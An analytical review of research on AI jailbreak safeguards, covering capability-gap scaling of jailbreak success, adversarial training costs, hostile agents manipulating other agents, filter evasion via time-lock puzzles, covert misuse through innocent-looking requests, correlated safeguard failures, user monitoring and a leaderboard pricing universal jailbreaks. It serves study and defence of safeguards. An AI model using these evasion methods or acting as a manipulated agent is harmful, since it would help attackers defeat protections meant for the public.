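On this forecast, safeguards improve with capability, and no level of capability makes them fail. Each time the target halves its error rate near the top of the scale, the odds of a successful jailbreak fall by a factor of about 3.3 (2^1.73). Once *E* is small, the product of the number of attempts, the harm per evasion and the size of the harm could triple with each halving, and the residual risk would still fall slightly.

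These success rates are for 25 attempts per request, and an attacker who makes more attempts will do better. If every request were equally hard and every attempt independent, a 6% success rate in 25 attempts would grow to 21% in 100 attempts and 90% in 1,000. This overstates the benefit of persistence, because some requests are much harder than others and attacks on the easy ones succeed early. But a low success rate in 25 attempts is still weak evidence about an attacker who can keep trying.

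### An attacker who keeps pace

An attacker might use an AI model to write the jailbreaks. If that model improves as fast as the targets do, the gap stays the same, and the curve predicts that the safeguards will hold exactly as well as before, even though the targets are much better. For example, in a series of models scoring 50%, 75%, 90% and 96.4%, each model has three times the previous one's odds of a correct answer, so the gap between neighbours is always −1.1. If the attacker always uses the previous model in the series against the newest one, the predicted success rate is 37% every time (6% if −0.79 is the intercept).

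More generally, if the attacker's log-odds score grows at a rate *g*ₐ per year and the target's at *g*ₜ, then

d logit(success)/d(time) = *k*(*g*ₐ − *g*ₜ)

The person with fixed ability is the case *g*ₐ = 0. When the rates are equal, there is no trend, and when attackers are catching up, the same equation predicts that safeguards get worse. Which case applies depends on the gap between the newest guarded models and the best models that attackers can use freely, not on the curve itself.

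A gap that is constant on one scale may grow on another. If an attacker always scores ten percentage points below the target, the gap in log-odds widens as the target approaches 100%. The attacker's predicted success rate is 65% against a target scoring 70%, 33% against one scoring 95%, and 5% against one scoring 99%. If the attacker instead stays a constant number of months behind, predicted success stays the same only if log-odds scores grow by the same amount each month.

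Most attackers will probably combine their own skill with an AI model's. As a crude approximation, suppose they do as well as the better of the two. For someone with the assumed human score and a helper model 1.1 units behind the newest one, their own skill is the better of the two until the targets reach about 96%, and success declines as in the table. After that, the helper is the better attacker, and success stays at 37% instead of continuing towards zero. A few years of falling success rates would therefore be consistent with both the hopeful forecast and one in which the decline is about to stop.

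Older models are easier to jailbreak than either forecast implies, because a deployed model stays the same while attackers' tools improve. In the series above, attacks on the model that scores 75% succeed 37% of the time when it is new, 80% once attackers have an equally capable model, and 96% once theirs is a generation ahead. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model.

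### Weak points in the forecast

The paper assumes a human score of 89.8% and gives no source for it. Reaching that score would take expert knowledge of law, physics and medicine, which no single red-teamer has. If a score of 50% represents the attacker better, jailbreak success falls to one half when targets score 69%, rather than 95%. A person's score may also be a poor predictor of their skill at jailbreaking. The correlation between the two comes from AI models, where nearly all abilities rise together, whereas a person can be good at manipulation and bad at chemistry.

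Extrapolating to future models is also difficult, because the available data hardly distinguish the best two definitions of the gap that the researchers tried. The ratio of the scores, ln(*a*/*t*), fitted slightly better than the difference in log-odds (an average *R*² of 0.66 against 0.64 on the log-odds scale). They chose the difference in log-odds because they expect it to work better for future models, which will score near the top of the benchmark.

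The forecast depends heavily on whether the gap is measured in log-odds or as a ratio. In log-odds, a target's lead over a person can grow without limit. With a ratio, even a perfect target leads a person who scores 89.8% by only 0.11. If the ratio's slope matches the fitted curve at scores around 50%, a human attacker's success rate falls from 80% against an equally capable model to a minimum of about 73% against a perfect one. Benchmark scores near 100% are also a poor measure of capability. In log-odds, the step from 98% to 99% is as large as the step from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions could shift the forecast considerably.

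The forecast also assumes that only the gap matters, so that a better target has the same effect as a worse attacker. It follows one human attacker across many targets, but each fitted line describes many attackers against one target. The published lines allow a rough check. For a hypothetical attacker who scores 50%, the median curve predicts that success will fall from 99% against the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 61% against the largest, while the lines for those two models give 96% and 85%. For the Llama 3 models that follow the general trend, the median curve predicts a fall from 98% against the one-billion-parameter model to 66% against the newest 70-billion one, but the lines give 63% and 65%. The check is approximate because it relies on slopes and intercepts that the paper reports separately, from fits that used only some of the attack methods. Still, it suggests that within a family,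 extra capability protects the target much less than the forecast assumes.

The steep fall in success across the whole set of targets comes largely from the closed frontier models, all of which outscored every attacker. Their developers may also have put more work into safety training. The experiment included no attacker of equal strength, so it cannot show how much of these models' resistance comes from capability and how much from extra safety training. If most of it comes from the training, a developer who stopped investing in safety would not get the predicted improvement from capability alone.

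The four methods cover only part of what attackers do. People reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, while the simulated attackers start afresh with each request. Automated searches that need access to a model's parameters tend to be more effective than persuasion and often find inputs that no person would write. A developer could also train a small model specifically to attack others, and its MMLU-Pro score would then understate the threat, though attackers trained against one target have so far transferred poorly to newer ones. In the researchers' comparison, stronger methods let attackers succeed across a larger capability gap and also made the curve steeper, so any new method would change the forecast.

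Success rates also depend on the choice of requests. All attackers did substantially better on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests related to catastrophic risks, than on HarmBench. The relationship with attacker capability was similar on both, so the trend seems more reliable than any particular percentage.

None of the attackers was a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), but several targets were. For o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fitted slopes lie between 0.9 and 1.2, well below the median of 1.73, so a better attacker gains less against these models than against older ones. If the same slope applies to improvements in the target, halving its error rate would only about halve the odds of a jailbreak, compared with a 3.3-fold reduction at the median slope. But the fits for these four models are among the loosest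 in the study.

### Does scale alone make a model robust?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), later published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, held the attack method fixed to isolate what happens to the target as it grows. It varied the target's size, the amount of safety training and the computation spent on the attack. The attacks add a short string of text to the input, chosen either at random or by an automated search. This kind of attacker has no general intelligence to measure, so its strength depends on the method and on how long it runs.

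Most of the targets were classifiers, models that sort inputs into two categories. Their six tasks were detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, judging which answers are helpful, judging which are harmless, checking whether two passwords match and comparing the lengths of two words. An attack succeeds only if it makes the model misclassify something it had classified correctly. The targets came from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and from Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. The researchers also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests.

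Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were harder to fool on only some tasks. On film reviews, the main attack almost always succeeded against the smallest Pythia model and succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about fifty times smaller. On word length, size made no apparent difference. Results for Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed. The chat models, however, became steadily harder to attack as their size increased. Howe and colleagues think this is probably because they had already undergone safety training.

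In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added the new attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round used so much more computation that they needed more in total. Large models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

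Size had a clearer benefit when the attack differed from the one used in training. After training against text added at the end of the input, large models also resisted text placed nearly at the end, whereas small models improved slowly or stopped improving. Training did not reliably protect any model against text placed at the beginning. Larger models thus seem to generalize somewhat more broadly from the same training, which supports the hopeful view of refusal as a skill, but only for attacks that resemble those used in training.

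### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation spent on adversarial training with the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, the relationship looks roughly like this:

attack computation ∝ (training computation)^*s*

The exponent *s* was below 1 for every model size studied, so the attacker gains more than the developer when both double their spending. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a developer who trained 100 times as much would raise the attacker's cost only tenfold.

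Larger models shifted this relationship in the defender's favour, so that an attacker needed more computation against the same amount of training. If the shift continues beyond the sizes tested, sufficiently large models would eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. Increasing safety training along with model size could therefore make models safer, even though additional training at any fixed size does not keep up with attackers.

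The comparison doesn't account for how often each side has to repeat its work. The attacker in this experiment runs a new search for every input, while the developer trains once to protect every user. A developer may therefore accept a worse exponent if the attacker has to repeat the search for each request. A universal jailbreak would remove that advantage because the attacker could reuse it across requests.

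Later work is broadly compatible with these results. Panfilov and colleagues cite research by Zaremba and others (2025) in which attacks were less successful when the model had more computation to reason before answering, and research by Boreiko and others (2025) in which attacks were more successful when the attacker had more computation. Panfilov and colleagues' own experiment shows that a more capable attacker can have the same effect as a longer search, at least where the attack consists of persuasion.

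The spam and word-length results are a reason not to assume that refusal improves automatically with intelligence, but they come from small models. The largest had 14 billion parameters, and most were only classifiers. Howe and colleagues point out that classifiers are important in their own right because developers use them as filters. The evidence for open-ended conversation is more limited and comes from about five sizes of a single model family.

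### Models that act as well as answer

The attacks discussed so far succeed when the model gives an answer or a classification it shouldn't. An AI agent can also send messages, buy things and delete files. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) found that more capable agents were mostly easier to manipulate into doing harm.

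Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, simulates five groups of cooperating agents, whose tasks are planning trips, assisting a user, writing financial articles, writing software and debating a question. One agent in the group is secretly hostile and tries to get another agent to carry out one of 238 harmful actions, such as making an unauthorised purchase or putting a security flaw into a program. All the tools are simulated. This differs a little from misuse by a customer because the attacker is inside the system, but the researchers also tried a cruder attack that adds a fixed instruction to the user's request.

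| Model behind the agents | Success of a hostile agent | Success of a fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 68% | 52% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen3, a reasoning model | 40% | 41% |

The hostile agent always runs on the same model as its victims, so the capability gap is zero. Success still rises by about 14 percentage points from the smaller to the larger Llama, and by 13 from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, although the median curve implies it should stay constant. More generally, Nöther and colleagues report that agents that produce better work are also more vulnerable.

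The fixed instruction is the same sentence in every attack, yet it succeeds 12 points more often on the larger Llama model than on the smaller one. A more capable attacker therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something about the larger model makes it easier to jailbreak.

Competence may explain part of this. An attack counts as successful only if an agent carries out the action, and an agent that calls its tools in the wrong order will fail at harmful tasks just as it fails at harmless ones. The success rate therefore combines *E*, the chance of evading the safeguards, with the first part of *H*, the chance that evasion leads to harm. Howe and colleagues removed this effect by counting only inputs that the model could already handle. BAD-ACTS does not remove it, so a model could become somewhat better at refusing and still do more harm, because it completes more of the harmful tasks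 it does not refuse.

Safety training may also lag behind what agents can do, because developers have had longer to train models not to write harmful text than not to take harmful actions. Attacks tended to fail more often when the text itself was harmful, such as offensive messages, than when the harm came from an action specific to agents, such as deleting files.

Qwen3, a reasoning model, is the main exception. Hostile agents' success rate against it averaged 40%, the lowest of the eight models tested. It resisted best in the debates, where a hostile agent succeeded only 13% of the time, but in the travel-planning group hostile agents succeeded in 95% of cases, more often than against any other model. Because the results vary so much, the average gives little basis for predicting how a reasoning model will behave in a setting other than the five tested. Qwen3 is also a single model, and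 it differs from Qwen2.5 in more than its reasoning.

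## Filters that are weaker than the model they guard

Even a model that refuses well usually has filters around it, and these may matter more than the refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Anthropic builds against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cites an earlier finding that the whole system's robustness depends more on the filter than on anything else. But filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, so a model may be able to interpret a request that its filter cannot.

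### Why filters are small

Nearly all traffic is harmless, but a filter has to read all of it, which adds to the cost of every answer. A filter as large as the model would roughly double that cost, and a slow one would delay each answer. Anthropic's first generation of filters increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this made the filters less practical to deploy. In a later version, the company retrained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to guard the larger Claude Opus 4. An even smaller model, about a third of Haiku's size, read everything first and passed only the most suspicious tenth or so to Haiku.

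A filter's smaller size does no harm as long as the filter can follow the conversation. But a better model knows more languages and more specialist vocabulary, and can carry out more roundabout instructions, so the range of requests that the model understands but the filter doesn't could grow. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that attackers can exploit such a gap to evade detection.

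Whether the gap grows depends partly on how much the developer spends on the filter. Suppose each generation of models costs ten times as much to run as the last, and ability depends only on running cost. If the developer always spends 5% of the model's running cost on the filter, the next generation's filter will cost half as much to run as today's model. Filters then stay about 1.3 generations behind (log₁₀ 20 ≈ 1.3). A steady lag need not make things worse, just as it did not for attackers on the capability-gap curve. If the developer keeps the same filter, the filter falls another generation behind with every release.

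Filters also have an easier task than the models they guard. A filter that could never design a nerve agent may still recognise a conversation about one, and a small model can perform well at a single narrow task it was trained for. The filter's lag behind the model therefore matters mainly where an attacker can disguise what the conversation is about.

### An impossibility result

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that, for some models, no filter can work if it uses much less computation than the model. The proof assumes black-box access, meaning that the designers can send the model any number of prompts while building the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's parameters or inner workings when it runs. The filter must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could simply reject everything.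 The limit on computation matters because, they argue, a filter as powerful as the model could do the model's job, and its makers would then have to find a way to make the filter safe.

The paper's main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. This harmful source is about as quick to run as the innocent one.

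The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic puzzles, which date from 1996, let someone lock a message quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computation that extra computers working in parallel cannot speed up. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in an innocent-looking prompt by locking it in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

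More computation would let the filter withstand this particular construction, but not if someone has built the model to help the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the attacker can use a public key that belongs to the model, harmful prompts can get past every filter that runs in polynomial time, which covers nearly any practical computation. These versions need only the more basic cryptographic assumption that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) or public-key encryption exist. Ball and colleagues also show that a filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them can fail if there are hidden watermarks that survive the rewriting.

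The result for answers is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For every model there is another, about as fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless ones. This again assumes time-lock puzzles. The result is possible because the proof treats whether an answer is harmful as a fact about the world that neither the model nor the filter can look up. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for a known weapon are usually closer to that easy case, so the theorem about answers seems less relevant to misuse than the one about prompts.

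Neither theorem shows how often such inputs arise in practice or how much effort they would take an attacker to produce. The proof relies on a specially designed model as well as specially chosen prompts, whereas someone attacking a commercial product can choose only the prompts. The model in the proof searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle before doing anything else, and no developer has a reason to build that. Ball and colleagues concede that the construction is contrived but reply that weaknesses of this sort have turned out to be real before. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital money), which exploited a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it does not make the attack likely.

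The result also does not identify a capability level at which the problem begins. The theorem applies to filters that run "much faster" than the model, but this is too imprecise to determine whether a filter with a third of the model's compute is safe or one with a thirtieth is certain to fail. More capable models can carry out longer and stranger instructions, which may bring them closer to the model in the proof, but how close they are is an empirical question. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but they have proved only that no general method of building such filters works for every model.

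### Reading the model's internals

The black-box condition suggests a solution, which is to let the filter look inside the model. Anthropic has begun to do this with probes. A probe is a simple formula that checks the numbers a model computes as it works for patterns that accompany harmful content. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe needs almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open-weight model takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter.

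Their newest system runs a probe on all traffic and sends the suspicious 5.5% to a filter based on Haiku 4.5, then combines the two scores. They compared it with three earlier designs. In the table, an attack counts as a serious failure if it got more than five of eight test questions answered at least half as fully as an unguarded model would answer them.

| Design | Computation (first row = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
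|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cheapest design also has the lowest failure rate, so a cheap filter can still be effective. But the rates are based on very few failures (13, 2, 5 and 1). If the newest design were no better than the oldest, there would still be about a one in seven chance of a result at least this good. Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

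A probe may keep up with an increasingly capable model better than a separate filter does, because it uses what the model has already computed about the request. If the model can decode a disguised request, the disguise may also be detectable by the probe. The theorem about prompts therefore does not apply to the probe, but the probe can still miss patterns that were absent from its training examples, and it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did.

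### When the text does not contain the answer

A vaccine researcher and a would-be bioterrorist might both ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Wybitul uses this example to illustrate the dual-use dilemma. Blocking the question turns away the researcher, but allowing it may help the bioterrorist. A more intelligent filter would help little here, because the text does not show who is asking or why, and users who explain themselves may be lying.

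Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually lacks the context to tell misuse from legitimate use. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page or the attachment, which the model never receives. A developer could prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask are about synthetic biology in general. The paper allows a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the purpose.

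They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, at the point where someone tries to use its output. For phishing, those are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Rescorla (2026) takes a similar view in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. He describes the guardrails on hosted models as "modestly effective" and urges policy makers to focus on the downstream effects of misuse.

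The argument is strongest when harmful and harmless requests are identical, and weaker when someone asks outright how to make a particular weapon, since blocking that request does very little harm to innocent users. Narayanan and Kapoor also played down AI's contribution to biological weapons in 2024, partly because the information was already on the internet. Wybitul cites a later finding that leading models have more tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out, than 94% of expert virologists. That makes ambiguous answers more valuable to both innocent and malicious users. Of the four risk factors, *E* stays close to 1 for a request that looks legitimate, however capable the model is, while *H* can keep rising.

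Wybitul proposes supplying the missing context by verifying users. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, each with its own entry requirement. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. Laboratory protocols for gene editing might require proof of identity, which costs under $2 per user, and the question about surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. When the model began an answer in a restricted category, the system would check the user's credentials and then continue, refuse or ask for verification.

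Legitimate users can only gain if a developer requires verification just for requests it would otherwise refuse. Requiring it for answers that anyone can now get burdens them more, but Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, compared with a wrongful refusal rate of about 0.5% for Anthropic's early filters. The comparison looks less favourable now that the newest system refuses 0.05%, although having to verify once is less of a nuisance than being refused.

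*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to cybersecurity. Filters could restrict sensitive abilities to trusted researchers, or developers could give some users a version of a general model that performs only defensive tasks.

Verifying users still requires a filter to recognise which category an answer belongs to, and a weak filter can get this wrong. Wybitul suggests storing each kind of restricted knowledge in a separate module of the model and checking the user's credentials whenever that module becomes active. An attacker who prevented the module from activating would also lose the knowledge in it. This would close the gap in capability between filter and model, but the idea was untested when Wybitul proposed it.

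Access controls have drawbacks. Linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access, and some dangerous knowledge may be inseparable from what harmless work requires. A certificate is also weak evidence of a person's future intentions. Wybitul nevertheless expects the case for access controls to strengthen as models improve, because restricted answers will become more valuable to professionals and more dangerous if misused.

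### Harm from answers that look harmless

Without access controls, an attacker can try to get a harmful task done through requests that each look innocent. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps someone who also has a weak model with no safeguards. For a set of harmful tasks *T*, they define misuse uplift as

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

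Here *r*_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the help of the strong, guarded model, and *r*_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. The definition covers only task completion, a narrower measure than the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm.

The tasks had to be too hard for weak models and harmful enough for guarded ones to refuse. The researchers kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions out of 4,800 machine-written candidates. The table shows the share of these questions for which they obtained correct answers with the help of four guarded models.

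| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best conventional jailbreak tested | Innocent-looking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 refused almost every harmful request made directly and held up well against jailbreaks, but its safeguards were much less effective against an attacker who never asked for anything visibly harmful. On questions the strong model would answer anyway, this indirect approach did worse than asking directly, so its advantage comes from avoiding refusals.

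The experiment is better evidence that attackers can bypass refusals than that they need to. The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% is larger than the uplift from GPT-5. The weak model scored about as well as a guesser, which would be roughly 25% if the questions had four options, so the uplift would be about 25 percentage points. The uplift also depends on the choice of weak model. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which three strong models, all willing to answer, agreed, and one of the three was DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. An attacker who could run a compliant copy of it would get every question right by the benchmark's own standard and gain nothing from GPT-5.

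The requests are also hard to detect one at a time. Brown and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A small filter trained on examples of both kinds of attack reached 0.89 on conventional jailbreaks but only 0.76 on the innocent-looking requests.

Looking across a user's whole history recovers some of the loss. The researchers had a monitor judge up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests together. This raised the AUC of an 8-billion-parameter monitor only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of a 70-billion-parameter monitor from 0.71 to 0.86. A monitor apparently has to be fairly capable before the extra context helps much, which is an argument against making monitors too small.

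Even a score of 0.86 could mean, for instance, catching 78% of attackers while flagging 22% of everyone else. If 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, only about 1 in 2,800 flagged users would be one. Attackers who also made many ordinary requests were even harder to identify. The method also assumes that the developer can connect all of a person's requests.

Harmless answers can also make other models more dangerous. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model on harmless answers from a guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On chemical-weapons tasks, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted version of Claude. Training on harmful answers worked better, so the safeguards still had some effect. But the gain increased with the capability of the guarded model, and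 a filter that looks only for harmful content would not stop it. The 40% figure is approximate because an AI judge scored the results. The judge agreed with human experts on 88% of comparisons, but caught only about half of the errors that the researchers planted in sample answers.

### Layers that fail together

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, describes how much developers can gain by stacking safeguards. Let εⱼ be the chance that layer *j* misses a dangerous request. If an attack succeeds only when every layer misses it, and the layers fail independently, the chance of success is at most the product of the εⱼ. Three such layers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss 1 in 1,000.

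Layers often share weaknesses, however. They may come from the same family of models, learn from the same examples or run on the same servers. Suppose that with probability γ something happens that disables all of them at once, and that otherwise they fail independently. Then

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂ε₃

With γ = 2% and three layers that each miss 10%, this gives a miss rate of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is 21 times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently. Adding two more layers of the same quality would only lower the rate to 2.001%, and cutting each layer's miss rate from 10% to 1% would have about the same effect. Halving γ would lower it to 1.1%. Without any assumption about how the failures are related, the stack is only guaranteed to do no worse than its best layer, which here misses 10%.

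Testing the layers separately would not reveal the problem. Each layer would miss 11.8% of attacks, including the shared failures, and multiplying the three rates would suggest that the stack misses only 0.16%.

Filters can fail together for ordinary reasons. While Anthropic's filters were not running on its contractors' traffic, adding another filter to the same system would not have helped. Attackers also look for weaknesses that filters share, so γ could be much higher after a long search than when a developer measures it on ordinary attacks. More capable attackers would presumably find these weaknesses sooner.

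The remedy is to use layers that fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of 0.2 between their misses raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 2.8%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate filter were less correlated than those of two separate filters, which probably explains why the probe and filter together stopped more attacks. They measured correlation between scores, not misses, so their result does not provide a value for γ.

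### Catching the person

When GPT-4 was current, some AI safety researchers argued that a developer could prevent catastrophic misuse even if every model and monitor remained easy to jailbreak. They reasoned that someone without expertise might need hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon, and the developer would have to catch only one of the requests to ban the person and call the police.

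In this plan, the general model would learn as little dangerous biology as possible. Scientists who needed more would use a separate service, after showing a passport and perhaps paying five times the usual price. Several different monitors would score each request, and human experts would review the most suspicious ones. Suppose the experts can review 1 request in 1,000, and this catches only 5% of a skilled attacker's harmful requests. If building the weapon takes 100 such requests, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

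This makes repetition, which usually helps an attacker, a risk for them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that judging an account is easier than judging a single query, because investigators may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes the attack itself. They also think the prospect of suspension or prosecution may deter people.

The 99.4% figure assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught. If 2% of attackers have a method that none of the monitors can detect, they are never caught, however many requests they make, so at least 2% of attackers escape. Shared failures limit layered filters in the same way. Even a 0.6% chance of escape means that about one of 200 determined attackers gets through. The plan therefore has the developer strengthen the monitoring or close the service after discovering several serious attempts, which works only if the developer detects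 most of them. Banning an attacker also achieves little if that person can easily open another account.

For cybercrime, the same reasoning allows looser monitoring, but penalties would also be weaker. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that is not far better than them adds harm mainly by making their work cheaper, and it might take 100,000 requests to do $100 million of damage. A developer can tolerate missing many of those requests. But it can't easily move programming to a separate service or demand a passport from every programmer, so bans would be harder to enforce.

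The plan is most sensitive to the number of requests, which a more capable model may reduce. The table still assumes that the outcome of each request is independent of the others.

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker at 5% per request | Detection rate per request needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 3 | 14% | 78% |
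| 1 | 5% | 99% |

A monitor that catches only 1 request in 20 is good enough for the cases at the top of the table but nearly useless for those at the bottom. If a single answer can do the damage, banning the user afterwards is too late, and the developer again depends on a filter that can recognise the request before the model answers it.

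## What safeguard tests show across model generations

At a few companies, deployed safeguards have become much harder to break, mainly for requests about biological weapons. Elsewhere, the newest tests show less progress. In July 2026, an attacker with the right tools could still break the safeguards on two leading companies' flagship models for a few hundred dollars.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

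Those prices come from FAR.AI, a research non-profit that launched a public ranking of safeguards on 29 July 2026. For the ranking's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI attacked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI with the same 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. It built them from 67 components, mostly adapted from published research, public code and online forums. A program combined the components at random to make 1,000 candidates, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

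The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains. Half were technical questions with almost no innocent use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. FAR.AI counted a candidate as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, a looser standard than the usual "nearly all".

To turn the search into a price, FAR.AI imagines an attacker who has its toolkit, works through the candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Survivors get a longer test, of 103 requests in all, to check that they are reliable. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

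cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*n*/*W*) × *d*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that survive the first eight requests, *n* is the number of candidates, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. The last factor, *d*, is 1 if the successful candidates are all different and is larger if they are near-copies, because ten variations on one trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate tricks.

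Suppose each request costs 2 cents, 5% of candidates pass the first test of eight requests, 1% of all candidates pass both tests, and *d* is 2. The attacker then pays about $51. If the attacker ran all 103 requests on every candidate instead of dropping those that fail the first test, the price would be $412.

FAR.AI's estimates for an attacker who uses the quick test are as follows:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
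|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The entries marked "over" are lower bounds, for cases where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. They rely on a statistical rule of thumb that if none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 candidates of that kind would. The true price could be much higher, and there may be no universal jailbreak to find. The price could also be lower for someone who uses a different kind of attack. Because the bound is the same for all these entries, it cannot show whether Fable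 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected.

The price covers only the queries, and leaves out the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's and the effect of account bans. The attacker in the $51 example sends about 2,550 harmful requests, which a developer with good monitoring might well notice. FAR.AI therefore uses the figures to compare models, not to estimate what a real attacker would pay. The models stay in the same order when the assumptions change, although the prices shift.

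*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public summary, gives lower prices for Grok 4.5, at $58 overall and $24 for cyber. These appear to be averages, FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks. Near-copies count as separate successes in such an average, so it can be lower than the price of finding the first jailbreak. This may be why cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by average price but the most expensive of the four it fails by the price of the first jailbreak.

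### How firm are the leaderboard's results?

The contrast between the two pairs of models is probably not an accident of the random search, because it also appears with an experienced red-teamer's candidates. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random candidates and 77% of the red-teamer's were universal in at least one domain. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer's experience made a candidate at least 12 times as likely to succeed as a random one, even though the candidates were not tailored to any particular model. Against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither set produced a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI screened these two at a medium reasoning setting, and *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.

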